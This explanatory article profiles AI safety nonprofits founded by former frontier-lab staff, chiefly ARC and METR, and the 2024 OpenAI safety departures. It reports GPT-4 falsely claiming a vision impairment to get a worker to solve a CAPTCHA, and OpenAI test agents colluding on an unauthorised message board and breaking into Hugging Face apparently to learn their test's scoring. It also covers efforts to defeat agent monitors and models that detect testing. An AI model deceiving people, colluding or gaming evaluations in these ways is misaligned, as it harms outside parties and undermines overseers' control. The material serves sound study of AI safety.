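# AI safety nonprofits founded by former employees of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic

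## Which nonprofits were founded by people who left frontier labs?

Since 2021, a handful of former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have founded at least six nonprofits that try to reduce the dangers of advanced AI. They include the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on how to make AI systems do what people intend, and METR, which tests what new models can do. Because the group is so small, including or excluding one borderline case can change any statement about it.

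OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are frontier labs, companies that train the most capable general AI models. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and DeepMind is Google's main AI laboratory. Anthropic, which makes Claude, began in 2021, when its founders quit OpenAI, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about dangers of AI development* (2026). All three labs employ safety staff. Some work on alignment, which means making AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Others run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do, especially where that could be dangerous. NDTV Profit reports that some researchers inside the labs think commercial pressure outweighs safety concerns, and that a number have left in protest.

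An AI safety nonprofit is a charity or other nonprofit organization whose main purpose is to reduce harm from advanced AI through research, evaluation, forecasting or policy work. Founders of these organizations include former lab employees and people from other backgrounds. For example, Yoshua Bengio, a university professor and one of the best-known researchers in the field, started LawZero with nearly $30 million in funding, according to The Decoder's *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero to develop safe AI systems*.

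Effective altruism (EA) is a movement, with its own organisations and donors, that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Reducing risk from AI is one of its main causes. EA overlaps with the rationalist community, which grew up around the internet forum LessWrong and discussed AI risk early. People publicly disagree about how far these two circles are behind the AI safety nonprofits. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about human extinction, some supporters of faster AI development described his exit as part of a coordinated plot, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. The same article reports that some funders of long-established safety groups have connections to EA.

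Two grantmakers have repeatedly funded these nonprofits. The larger is Coefficient Giving, which has its roots in effective altruism and was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. The other is the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which is funded mostly by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Both also gave to organisations that were not founded by former lab employees. For example, Tallinn and Open Philanthropy were among LawZero's backers.

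### The counting rule and the table

The table below lists nonprofits whose main purpose is AI safety, as defined above, and that have at least one founder who was employed by OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic before the founding. They are included regardless of why the founder left the lab or how many years passed before the founding.

| Organisation | Founder | Lab | Year | Type of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
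| Alignment Research Center (ARC) | Paul Christiano | OpenAI | 2021 | Alignment theory |
| METR | Beth Barnes | OpenAI | 2022; independent since December 2023 | Evaluations |
| AI Futures Project | Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI | 2024 | Forecasting and scenarios |
| AVERI | Miles Brundage | OpenAI | 2026 | Standards and advocacy for third-party audits |
| Resolution (at first Sequent) | Geoffrey Irving and six others | OpenAI and DeepMind (Irving) | 2026 | Alignment theory and automated research |
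| Sampura Research | Rishub Jain and Joshua Jacob | DeepMind (Jain) | 2026 | Human and AI oversight of models |

The evidence is clear for most rows. The AI Futures Project says it is a registered US charity and lists its executive director, Kokotajlo, as a former governance researcher at OpenAI. Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. He announced the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) on 15 January 2026, as Fortune reported that day in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). AVERI advocates and works on standards for third-party audits, in which a body outside a company's control examines its AI systems and safety practices.

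Jain, one of Sampura's two founders, joined DeepMind's safety team in 2023 and left the company in May 2026, according to NDTV Profit. The other founder, Jacob, comes from Google, and the article does not mention him working at DeepMind.

Five of the six organisations have a founder who worked at OpenAI, and two have a founder who worked at DeepMind (Irving worked at both). The list includes no former Anthropic employees. Half of the organisations were founded in 2026, so the list is growing fast. Six should be treated as a minimum, because a small nonprofit would be easy to miss if its founder didn't publicise a former lab job.

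### Founders on the edge of the rule

Palisade Research comes closest to being a nonprofit founded by someone who left Anthropic. It studies whether people can keep control of the most capable AI models and how well those models can hack. Its director, Jeffrey Ladish, helped build Anthropic's information security programme. Palisade's team page reads as though he was on Anthropic's staff, but Ladish writes on his own site that he did the work through Gordian, his security consulting company.

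Anthropic was one of Ladish's many clients, and he could have met his later colleagues and donors through any of the others. That is a good reason to leave Palisade out when asking whether working at a lab leads people to found nonprofits, but not a decisive one, because a contractor who secures a company's systems may learn more about the company than a junior employee does.

Internships raise a similar problem. Adam Gleave, co-founder and chief executive of the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, holds a doctorate from Berkeley. His profile, *Adam Gleave*, mentions earlier work at Google DeepMind alongside Jan Leike and Geoffrey Irving but gives no job title. The rule excludes interns because a doctoral student who spends some months at a lab usually remains based at a university. Gleave stays outside the table unless evidence of a regular post turns up. However, a strict employment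 test can miss connections made during short stays, and one of Gleave's was with a man who now leads another organisation on the list.

Irving writes in *Reflections on AISI* that he left DeepMind to join the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in December 2023. He started work there in April 2024 and later decided to leave for family reasons, to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area and start a nonprofit. Clark (2026) reported the launch of that nonprofit, Sequent, in *Import AI 461* in June, describing it as a union of researchers from the institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, an existing alignment theory organisation.

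Sequent soon renamed itself Resolution. Of its seven founders, Resolution lists former jobs at frontier labs only for Irving. By August it had merged with Timaeus and was approaching 30 staff, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*. Resolution meets the rule because Irving is the most senior founder and the research directors report to him. But his co-founders came to him through a government institute and another nonprofit, so Resolution would be excluded under a narrower rule that counted only people who went straight from a lab to a nonprofit of their own.

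The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) is excluded for different reasons. Its founder, Timnit Gebru, co-led an AI ethics team at Google until December 2020 and opened the institute a year later. DeepMind was then a separate company under the same parent, and Google didn't merge its Brain research group into it until 2023. Gebru would qualify if the criterion were past employment at Google instead of DeepMind.

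Gebru's nonprofit, DAIR, would still have to qualify as an AI safety organization. It concentrates on the harm that existing AI systems do to workers and communities, and Gebru is a prominent critic of the AI safety field. She belongs to a camp of researchers who, according to NDTV Profit, point to exploited workers, entrenched bias and concentrated power, and regard talk of existential risk as a distraction. Their work would count under a broad definition of "safety".

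The narrow reading limits the list to organisations that work on the danger from advanced AI. Effective altruists took up that danger as a cause, so the list will lean towards founders from EA circles. Any finding that most of the founders had EA connections has to allow for this selection effect.

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded ARC and later worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In September 2026 he returned to OpenAI by joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls the company. Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns* reports that he also sits on the board's Safety and Security Committee and is a non-voting observer on the operating company's board. None of these is a staff job, although the headline calls him a "hire". ARC would stay in the table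 even if he had rejoined the staff, because inclusion depends on what he had done by 2021. Whether a founder's return affects the nonprofit's independence is a separate question.

### Other ways out of a lab

People who leave frontier labs rarely found nonprofits. Those who start something new often start a company, and Anthropic is the most successful example. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, and Mira Murati, its former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab. David Silver left DeepMind for his own start-up, Ineffable Intelligence (Kahn, *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, January 2026).

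*What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026) cites The Economist's count of 29 new research companies of this kind, which appeared over two years and together raised $23 billion. Not all of their founders came from the three frontier labs, so the figures are not directly comparable with those for the six nonprofits, but the difference in scale is large.

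Several of these companies would meet the test of purpose, or come close, and are left out of the table only because of their legal form. Safe Superintelligence describes its aim as "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", and Anthropic has long presented itself as more safety-minded than the other leading developers. *xAI Co-Founder and Former DeepMind Engineer Igor Babuschkin Quits* (Aimuengheuwa, 2025) reported that Babuschkin, who had worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI before co-founding Elon Musk's company xAI, left xAI to start an investment firm with AI safety as one of its aims. Legal form matters here because a nonprofit has no shares to sell and must find donors, and who those donors are is part of the dispute.

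Other former employees join existing organizations. Irving went to a government institute first, and Christiano worked for one after ARC. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August 2026 and announced that he would join METR. He explains the decision in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026). Coxon has not founded anything so far. In November he planned to work for a nonprofit, perhaps in safety research, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026).

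Surprisingly few of the researchers who left most publicly have founded nonprofits. *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (Rai, 2026) lists three prominent researchers besides Benton who left leading AI companies amid disputes or warnings about safety: Coxon, Sutskever and Jan Leike, who with Sutskever had led OpenAI's work on aligning future systems. None of the three has started a nonprofit. Sutskever founded a company, and Leike moved from OpenAI to Anthropic.

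### Counting with and without METR

The totals depend most on how METR is counted. Barnes left OpenAI and joined ARC in 2022 to build an evaluations team. In December 2023 that team left ARC and became a separate legal body. There are good reasons to give METR its own row, because its founder has her own lab career and its work differs from ARC's. But it began inside ARC, which another former OpenAI researcher had already set up, so the two organisations' origins are not independent.

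Folding METR into ARC reduces the six cases to five. This hardly changes some proportions, such as the share of organisations with a founder from OpenAI, which goes from five in six to four in five, but it changes others a good deal. Suppose, purely for illustration, that Christiano and Barnes were the only founders with a documented link to an EA or rationalist organisation from before their first lab jobs. Treating METR as a separate case would count a single circle of colleagues twice, and two organisations in six (33 per cent) would have such a founder. With METR folded into ARC, the figure would be one in five (20 per cent).

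Leaving METR out to avoid double counting distorts the picture in another way. METR is the only organisation in the table that grew out of another one listed there, so it is the most direct sign that former lab employees help each other found organisations.

A strict count gives four organisations, treating METR and ARC as one and excluding Resolution because Irving worked in government between leaving the labs and founding it. A broader count that lists METR separately and includes Resolution, Palisade and FAR.AI gives eight, or nine with DAIR.

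## How did ARC and METR grow out of OpenAI?

Paul Christiano joined OpenAI in 2017 after a doctorate in learning theory, the mathematics of what machines can learn from data. He later ran its language-model alignment team, according to Filan's (2021) podcast interview with him. TIME calls him one of the principal architects of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people rank a model's responses by helpfulness, and the model learns to produce responses it predicts they will rank highly. Christiano's first project at OpenAI tried the idea on simulated robots and games, and showed that a system could learn goals that people can recognise but struggle to write down. He and his colleagues then adapted it to language models.

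Paul Christiano left OpenAI at the end of January 2021. He told TIME in 2023 that his main reason was wanting to return to theory, which was what he did best. He said he had spent four years on experiments largely because experimental alignment research was so undeveloped that someone had to get it started. Several of his collaborators had also just left to found Anthropic, so he had less to gain from staying close to the people who remained. He gave some thought to policy too, expecting that labs would need outside pressure to behave responsibly and that it would help to have people whom nobody saw as lab partisans. Christiano gave this account more than two years after leaving, when ARC was testing models for OpenAI and Anthropic, so he had some reason to be diplomatic. Even so, his stated reasons were very different from those of people who resigned in protest in later years.

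Christiano, who had left OpenAI, announced ARC on 26 April 2021. *Announcing the Alignment Research Center* (paulfchristiano, 2021) described the organisation as, for now, "just me, focusing on theoretical research". He thought there was a good chance that the work would greatly improve alignment within a few years, and a good chance that leading labs would put those improvements into practice. He wanted to build a small theory team first. Later he hoped to try out the resulting techniques, so that labs could adopt them more easily, and to work on forecasting and strategy. He did not list testing other companies' finished models, the work that became METR, among his plans.

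### Getting a model to report what it knows

ARC's first large research problem was eliciting latent knowledge. Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu set it out in a December 2021 report. The problem is how to train an AI system to report what it believes, when training may instead teach it to report what it predicts a person would believe.

Suppose a model guards a warehouse and its owners ask whether anything is missing. They train it by rewarding answers they judge correct. One possible model answers from what it has learned about the warehouse. Another predicts what the owners would conclude from the camera footage and gives that answer. As long as the owners judge correctly, both models give the same answers and earn the same reward, so the training doesn't favor the honest one. Their answers differ when a thief tampers with the cameras, and by then the owners are relying on the model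 because they can't check for themselves. If researchers could solve this problem, they could ask a powerful model whether its own actions were helpful and have grounds to trust the answer.

ARC works on such problems mostly on paper. According to its website, its researchers reject an algorithm as soon as they can tell a plausible story about how it eventually breaks down. This lets them go through many ideas quickly without building any. They acknowledge that they may reject a method that would have worked because real models have some helpful structure missing from their pessimistic story.

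### An evaluations team inside a theory group

Beth Barnes brought a more practical line of work to ARC in 2022. She had worked with DeepMind's chief scientist on forecasting progress in deep learning, according to her METR staff profile, *Beth Barnes*. At OpenAI she helped develop safety targets and checked code-writing models for signs of misalignment before release. She also ran experiments there on debate, a proposed way of supervising AI in which a person judges between opposing arguments. If her time at DeepMind was a regular job, three of the six nonprofits have a founder who worked there; otherwise, two do.

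Her team's best-known early test was of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. OpenAI gave ARC early access to several versions and asked it to assess the risk of power-seeking. ARC examined one form of this risk, whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. In one exercise, supervised by researchers, GPT-4 got past a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep bots off websites) by hiring a worker through the gig platform TaskRabbit. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. ARC also tested a version of Anthropic's Claude, and concluded that neither model appeared able to replicate on its own and become hard to shut down.

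The negative conclusion was a more important result than the better-known CAPTCHA episode, but ARC reached it with limited access to GPT-4. ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples), and a model that fails a task when only prompted may succeed after fine-tuning. Barnes returned to this worry in July 2024 in *34*, an episode of Filan's podcast. Before GPT-4's release, her team had forecast how often outsiders would later get the model to do things the team had thought impossible. The number of such surprises was at the low end of the forecast. That is decent evidence that the testers hadn't missed much, though Barnes said she still knew of no systematic way to rule out a trick nobody had tried.

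Barnes also described to Filan how her team builds an evaluation. The team starts with a threat model, a story of how something very bad might happen, and works out what an AI would have to do at each step. For a model that escapes and spreads, one step is finding computers to run on, perhaps by paying criminals for servers while a government tries to stop it. The team can't let a model commit real crimes, so it looks for a similar task that it can run safely and repeatedly. The most realistic version might take weeks and cost thousands of dollars in computing, so the team breaks it into shorter, cheaper tasks. Each of these changes makes the test less realistic. Barnes compared the difficulty to designing a job interview, where a candidate can fail through bad luck or a misunderstanding, or pass because they have seen the question before.

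ARC got this work partly because Christiano knew people at OpenAI and Anthropic. He told TIME that the case for evaluations was strong enough to interest labs without any personal relationship, but that these connections had made it "particularly easy".

### Why theory and evaluation separated

In September 2023 the evaluations team, then called ARC Evals, announced that it would leave ARC. On 4 December it became a separate nonprofit called METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. The only reason METR gives for the move in its list of announcements is that its "incubation period" at ARC was ending, which suggests that the arrangement was always meant to be temporary.

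ARC and METR probably separated because their daily work had little in common. A theory group needs a few good mathematicians and time, while evaluators need access to unreleased models, a way to protect the labs' secrets, engineers to keep the tests running, and skilled contractors to try the tasks. Nothing suggests a quarrel. Christiano served METR as a technical adviser and board member after the split, although he no longer has any role there, according to METR's *Paul Christiano*.

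Barnes's team had also moved into policy, and a group that recommends policies needs to speak publicly for itself. A week after announcing the split, the team published a description of responsible scaling policies, under which a lab commits in advance to stronger precautions once its models reach certain levels of ability.

The two groups also made different guesses about what researchers could find out in time. Barnes agreed with Filan's summary of her reasoning, which was that nobody has a good theory of how neural networks think, so it is safer to watch whether a model can complete a whole task. ARC's theorists were trying to develop such a theory. Both approaches could be right, because tests are useful now and a theory might be useful later, but they lead to very different organisations.

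### Measuring models by the length of their tasks

METR's best-known product since the split is the time horizon, which expresses a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a human expert. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks, then averages the times of those who succeed at each one. It then runs an AI agent on every task six times. Because the agent nearly always succeeds on very short tasks and nearly always fails on very long ones, METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to estimate the probability of success at each length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that probability is one half.

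GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes when METR first measured it, meaning that it was expected to succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert that long. But its success rate varied widely between tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

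People often misread the measure in other ways too. Agents usually finish two-hour tasks several times faster than people do, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works alone for two hours. The tasks come mostly from three technical fields and have clear instructions and automatic scoring, so the horizon also doesn't mean that the model can do any two hours of office work. METR compares its human times to those of a new hire or freelancer, who needs longer than someone who already knows the project.

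The choice of tasks also affects the result. When METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, with a confidence interval of 117 to 480 minutes. The estimated pace of progress rose too. For models released since 2024, the doubling time was 109 days with the old tasks and 89 days with the new ones. Horizons had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, so recent progress looks faster on either set, but how much faster depends partly on the tasks included.

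On 8 May 2026 METR reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that its current tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons. In January the enlarged set had contained only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of them and estimated the length of the other 26. When a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, there are too few failures to show the task length at which its success rate falls to one half.

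The "at least 16 hours" for Mythos Preview was still the latest result on METR's time-horizon page on 6 October, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR had evaluated two later models before their release, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. It published time-horizon figures for Sol but did not consider them robust. The Mythos Preview figure is only a lower bound, and it can't show whether progress has since sped up or slowed down.

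### From testing models to investigating labs

By then, Barnes thought that testing a model just before its public release was the wrong focus. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, she argued that the more important decisions come earlier. Once a company has trained a dangerous model, someone can steal it or staff can misuse it, even if it is never released. The company has also spent a lot of money on the model and will want to use it. Barnes wanted labs to examine their best existing models before starting a large training run and ask whether their precautions would be ready for the next model.

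Barnes added, in what she called "a bit of a hot take", that delaying a release for tests could do harm. A company can usually withdraw a released model, and in the meantime outside experts can examine it and raise the alarm. If the company keeps the model private, the gap between what the lab has and what anyone else has checked grows. She made an exception for models whose weights a company publishes, since nobody can recall those.

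An incident in July 2026 showed that a model could do damage before its developer decided whether to release it. AI agents that OpenAI was running in a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 28 July METR set out how independent researchers could investigate such incidents. According to The Decoder, it wanted them to establish which models were involved, what safeguards were active, and whether the agents had colluded or tried to deceive people. It also wanted them to look for causes in training, such as particular training runs that had rewarded the behaviour. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

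The investigation that followed was much shorter. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR worked on OpenAI's premises with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, for a total of six days, and they published their findings on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the agents coordinated the attack over several days on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked.

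The investigators wrote that, apart from exceptions they noted, OpenAI had not removed anything important to their conclusions. This makes the report more credible than a company's account of its own failure. But six days is well short of the weeks or months that METR had said a full inquiry might need. The investigation is better evidence of what the agents did than of why OpenAI's training produced agents that would do it.

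METR began by testing what GPT-4 could do, but now spends much of its effort on whether labs can control the models they run internally. Its president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony about the incident in September. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks trying to defeat the systems OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, and had found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March. METR also reviews parts of Anthropic's published risk reports, most recently on 5 November.

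### ARC after the split

Both organisations changed leaders in April 2024. At METR, Emma Abele became executive director and Barnes moved to head of research, though Barnes is now chief executive. Christiano stopped running ARC to become head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). His appointment had met objections at NIST because of his ties to effective altruism.

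ARC's research continued without him in charge. Jacob Hilton, another former OpenAI researcher, published an overview of its agenda and is now vice president of research. By late 2024 the team was trying to define mathematically what counts as an explanation of a neural network's behaviour. It hoped to use such explanations to spot when a new input might make a model behave abnormally. This continued the work on latent knowledge with a different method, since someone who understands why a model gives good answers could notice when it starts giving good-looking answers for a different reason.

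In 2025 the team settled on a more specific goal, which Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes as outperforming random sampling at understanding what a network will output. Sampling is the ordinary way to find out how a model behaves, and it involves running the model on many inputs and counting the results. It works badly for rare events. If a model does something catastrophic once in a billion uses, a tester would need about a billion runs to expect to see it once. A model that detects that it is being tested could also behave well in every run.

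ARC wants what it calls mechanistic estimates, which come from analysing how a computation works. The basic rule is never to assume that unexamined cases resemble examined ones. One of its researchers illustrates this with prime factors in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. Each number up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. If someone checks 100 numbers and finds that 60 score +1 and 40 score −1, the total is 20. A sampler divides this by 100 and estimates the average at 0.2. A mechanistic estimator starts from an argument that the two scores should be equally common and that one number's score carries no information about another's. It therefore changes its estimate only for the 100 numbers checked, and divides the total by 2³⁰ to get about 0.00000002.

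The estimate is only as good as the argument behind it. If the numbers had a hidden pattern, the estimator would not account for it until someone pointed it out. ARC responds with the strong claim that every such failure has a reason that people can find and build into the estimator.

ARC's clearest success so far is with simple networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies networks with randomly chosen weights. Each layer multiplies a list of *n* numbers by a table of weights and then applies a simple function to each result. The goal is to estimate the network's average output over random inputs. Sampling takes about 1/*ε*² runs to reach a typical error of *ε*, and each run takes about *n*² steps, so the total number of steps grows as *n*²/*ε*².

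The ARC team starts with a mathematical description of the inputs instead of running any through the network. The description includes the inputs' means, how they vary together, and further quantities called cumulants, which capture departures from a bell curve. The team then works out how each layer in turn changes this description, up to the output. For fixed depth and small enough errors, the best version of the method takes about *n*/*ε*² computation, which is less than sampling by a factor of *n*. In experiments on networks with four hidden layers and a width of 256, it sometimes beat sampling by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage grew as the events became rarer, which matters to ARC because its concern is rare catastrophes.

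These gains are real, but they are on networks very different from any commercial model. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so it has none of the structure that makes a trained model useful or dangerous. The method also works less well on deeper networks, and the proofs cover a narrower class of networks than the experiments.

To produce an aligned model, ARC would have to watch a network during training, identify each new piece of structure as it forms, and use it to improve the estimator. It could then estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe, and train the model to lower that estimate. The researcher who laid out this plan acknowledged that ARC did not yet have a single non-trivial example of learned structure that it fully understood, and wrote that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag". He could not explain how the team would detect that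 a model was giving good answers for the wrong reasons, and he doubted that anyone else at ARC could.

### Christiano's two bets

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026, though he had already been listed as an author on the random-networks paper in May. He kept working one day a week at the government institute, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and joined the OpenAI Foundation's board a month later. Explaining why he had passed up other work to lead ARC, he said its plan rests on two bets.

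The first bet is that every pattern in a computation has a good explanation. When a mathematician or physicist gets a surprising result from a calculation, someone eventually works out why and can then predict it. In machine learning, by contrast, anyone can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a certain kind of mathematics problem, but nobody can predict the rate by analysing the network. Christiano thinks this is because neural networks are larger and more complex, and that an explanation exists in principle. He considers this bet very likely to succeed.

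The second bet is that people can find these explanations with reasonable effort. Developers produce a model's abilities using gradient descent, an automatic procedure that makes repeated small adjustments to the network's weights to improve its results. Christiano hopes that a similar procedure could search for explanations, so that explaining an ability would not be much harder than producing it. He is somewhat encouraged by the history of mathematics, where people have generally been able to explain the patterns they found, but he puts the chance that this bet is right at less than 50%. That history supports this bet less strongly than the first, because it concerns patterns simple enough for a person to notice.

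He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals include automatically finding explanations in models trained on real-world data, and using them to answer questions that sampling can't. Including smaller benefits, he estimates that ARC's next few years of work would cut the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%. He did not derive these numbers from a model, and they are best read as his ranking of ARC against his other options.

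The case for ARC also depends on how likely other methods are to fail. Christiano estimates a 20–30% chance that existing techniques for aligning and controlling AI will break down before it becomes broadly superhuman, and he sees ARC as the best single backup plan if they do. One reader objected that this estimate was far too optimistic, which, if true, would make a backup worth more than Christiano claims. He argued that most of what companies call alignment is training models on exercises vaguely related to good behaviour, and that no current technique has a real chance of working on much more capable systems.

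Christiano has said that one of the main arguments against a project like ARC is that existing methods might be good enough in principle, and an AI takeover could still happen because companies apply them badly. In that case, more theory would do little to help, and the effort might be better spent on getting labs to use the methods they already have, which is closer to METR's work. He also thinks that ARC's approach is now specific enough to test. If it is going to fail, he sees a significant chance that the team will know between February and August 2027, six to twelve months after his return.

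## What did OpenAI's 2024 safety departures lead to?

At least 17 people who worked on safety or policy left OpenAI in 2024. Several of the safety staff had lost confidence in the company's leadership. Two of the people who left are known to have founded AI safety nonprofits. Daniel Kokotajlo started the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, and Miles Brundage later founded AVERI.

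### From the board crisis to the end of Superalignment

In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, over concerns about his candour. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist and a board member, voted for the firing. He soon apologised and joined more than 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees in signing a letter that asked for Altman's return. Altman was back within days, and the board lost three directors who had focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the industry's term for an AI that can do anything a human can.

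Gizmodo's *OpenAI Staffers Responsible for Safety Are Jumping Ship* checked an early copy of the staff letter, with 702 signatures, for the names of people who later quit. Kokotajlo, Jan Leike, Leopold Aschenbrenner and William Saunders were all missing. They may have signed later, but only about 9% of the staff were missing from that copy, so four prominent safety staff who later left are unlikely to have all been missing by chance.

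Kokotajlo had joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher whose job included forecasting AI progress. In 2023 he told Altman that the company should "pivot to safety". He says Altman claimed to agree but little changed, according to a New York Times report in the NZ Herald. He had started to consider leaving before the board crisis. The removal of the safety-focused directors "sort of sealed the deal", he told Goldman (2024) in *Exodus at OpenAI*.

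Saunders resigned in February 2024 and Kokotajlo in April. Aschenbrenner, Pavel Izmailov and Ryan Lowe had also left by mid-May, when Sutskever and Leike, who led the Superalignment team, resigned. OpenAI had set up the team in mid-2023 to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems far more capable than people. It had promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Someone from the team told TechCrunch that OpenAI often refused requests for even a fraction of that.

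Leike wrote publicly that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The company dissolved the team the same month. Some of its remaining members moved to other teams, where they could work on similar projects.

### The dispute over exit agreements

When asked why he had resigned, Saunders answered "no comment". In May 2024 Vox reported a likely reason for such silence. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement not to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. Even acknowledging its existence would breach it, according to the Vox report quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Anyone who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

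Kokotajlo refused and was prepared to lose all of his vested equity, which he estimated at about $1.7 million, or roughly 85% of his family's net worth.

Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He called the clause embarrassing and wrote that he hadn't known about it. Vox then published documents that cast doubt on his denial. Business Insider reported that they included the incorporation papers of the holding company that handles OpenAI's equity, which were dated 10 April 2023 and signed by Altman. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* concluded that Altman knew about the clause. His signature proves that he approved the papers, but he may not have read or remembered the relevant passages.

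OpenAI dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers, released former employees from it, and told them in writing that it would not cancel their equity whether or not they had signed. Otherwise, the clause would have prevented anyone who had signed from leading a nonprofit that openly criticised OpenAI.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of frontier labs published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, including all six who signed anonymously. The other two were Ramana Kumar, formerly of DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, then at DeepMind and formerly of Anthropic. Three leading AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

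The signatories argued that AI companies know much more about the risks of their systems than governments or the public do, and have financial reasons to keep that knowledge to themselves. Employees are therefore among the few people who can hold the companies to account. Ordinary whistleblower laws offer them little help because those laws protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the signatories involve nothing illegal.

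The signatories asked the companies for four commitments. Companies would not forbid or punish criticism about risk. They would let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They would allow open criticism, provided that trade secrets stayed protected. They would also not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. The signatories thought that staff should be free to go straight to the public until their company had a proper anonymous channel.

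OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that debate was crucial, and already had an anonymous hotline.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found only one specific allegation in the New York Times report. Kokotajlo claimed that in 2022 Microsoft had tested a version of Bing in India without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI, and that some OpenAI staff believed this version contained the unreleased GPT-4. Microsoft denied that the tests used any OpenAI model. Platformer suggested that the whistleblowers' agreements kept them from saying more. This is plausible even for Kokotajlo, who had kept his right to criticise OpenAI by refusing to sign but was still bound to keep its secrets.

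The signatories did not set up an organisation together, but two of the five former OpenAI employees who signed by name now hold senior posts at nonprofits. Jacob Hilton is at ARC, which a former colleague founded, and Kokotajlo is at the nonprofit he founded himself.

Kokotajlo and Saunders also campaigned for legislation. In August 2024 they wrote to the sponsor of SB 1047, a California bill that would have put safety requirements on the most powerful AI models. They told him that OpenAI's complaints about the bill did "not seem in good faith". Kokotajlo told Goldman that OpenAI's opposition was, in some sense, a betrayal of a 2022 plan in which companies would test their models for long-term risks and promise to act if a model crossed a dangerous threshold. Lawmakers would then use those promises as a template. METR's work on evaluations and responsible scaling policies fits the same plan,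 so Kokotajlo had lost faith in OpenAI's part in the plan more than in the plan itself.

### How many left, and where they went

In the same interview, Kokotajlo estimated that OpenAI had once had about 30 people working on AGI safety and that about 16 remained, which means nearly half had left. OpenAI responded with almost the same statement it had given about the June letter, and neither confirmed nor disputed the figures. His estimate depends on whom he counted as working on AGI safety, but it agrees well with the public record. Seven people had left by mid-May, and Goldman names eight more, for a total of 15: John Schulman (a co-founder of OpenAI), Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu, Jonathan Uesato, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda and Todor Markov.

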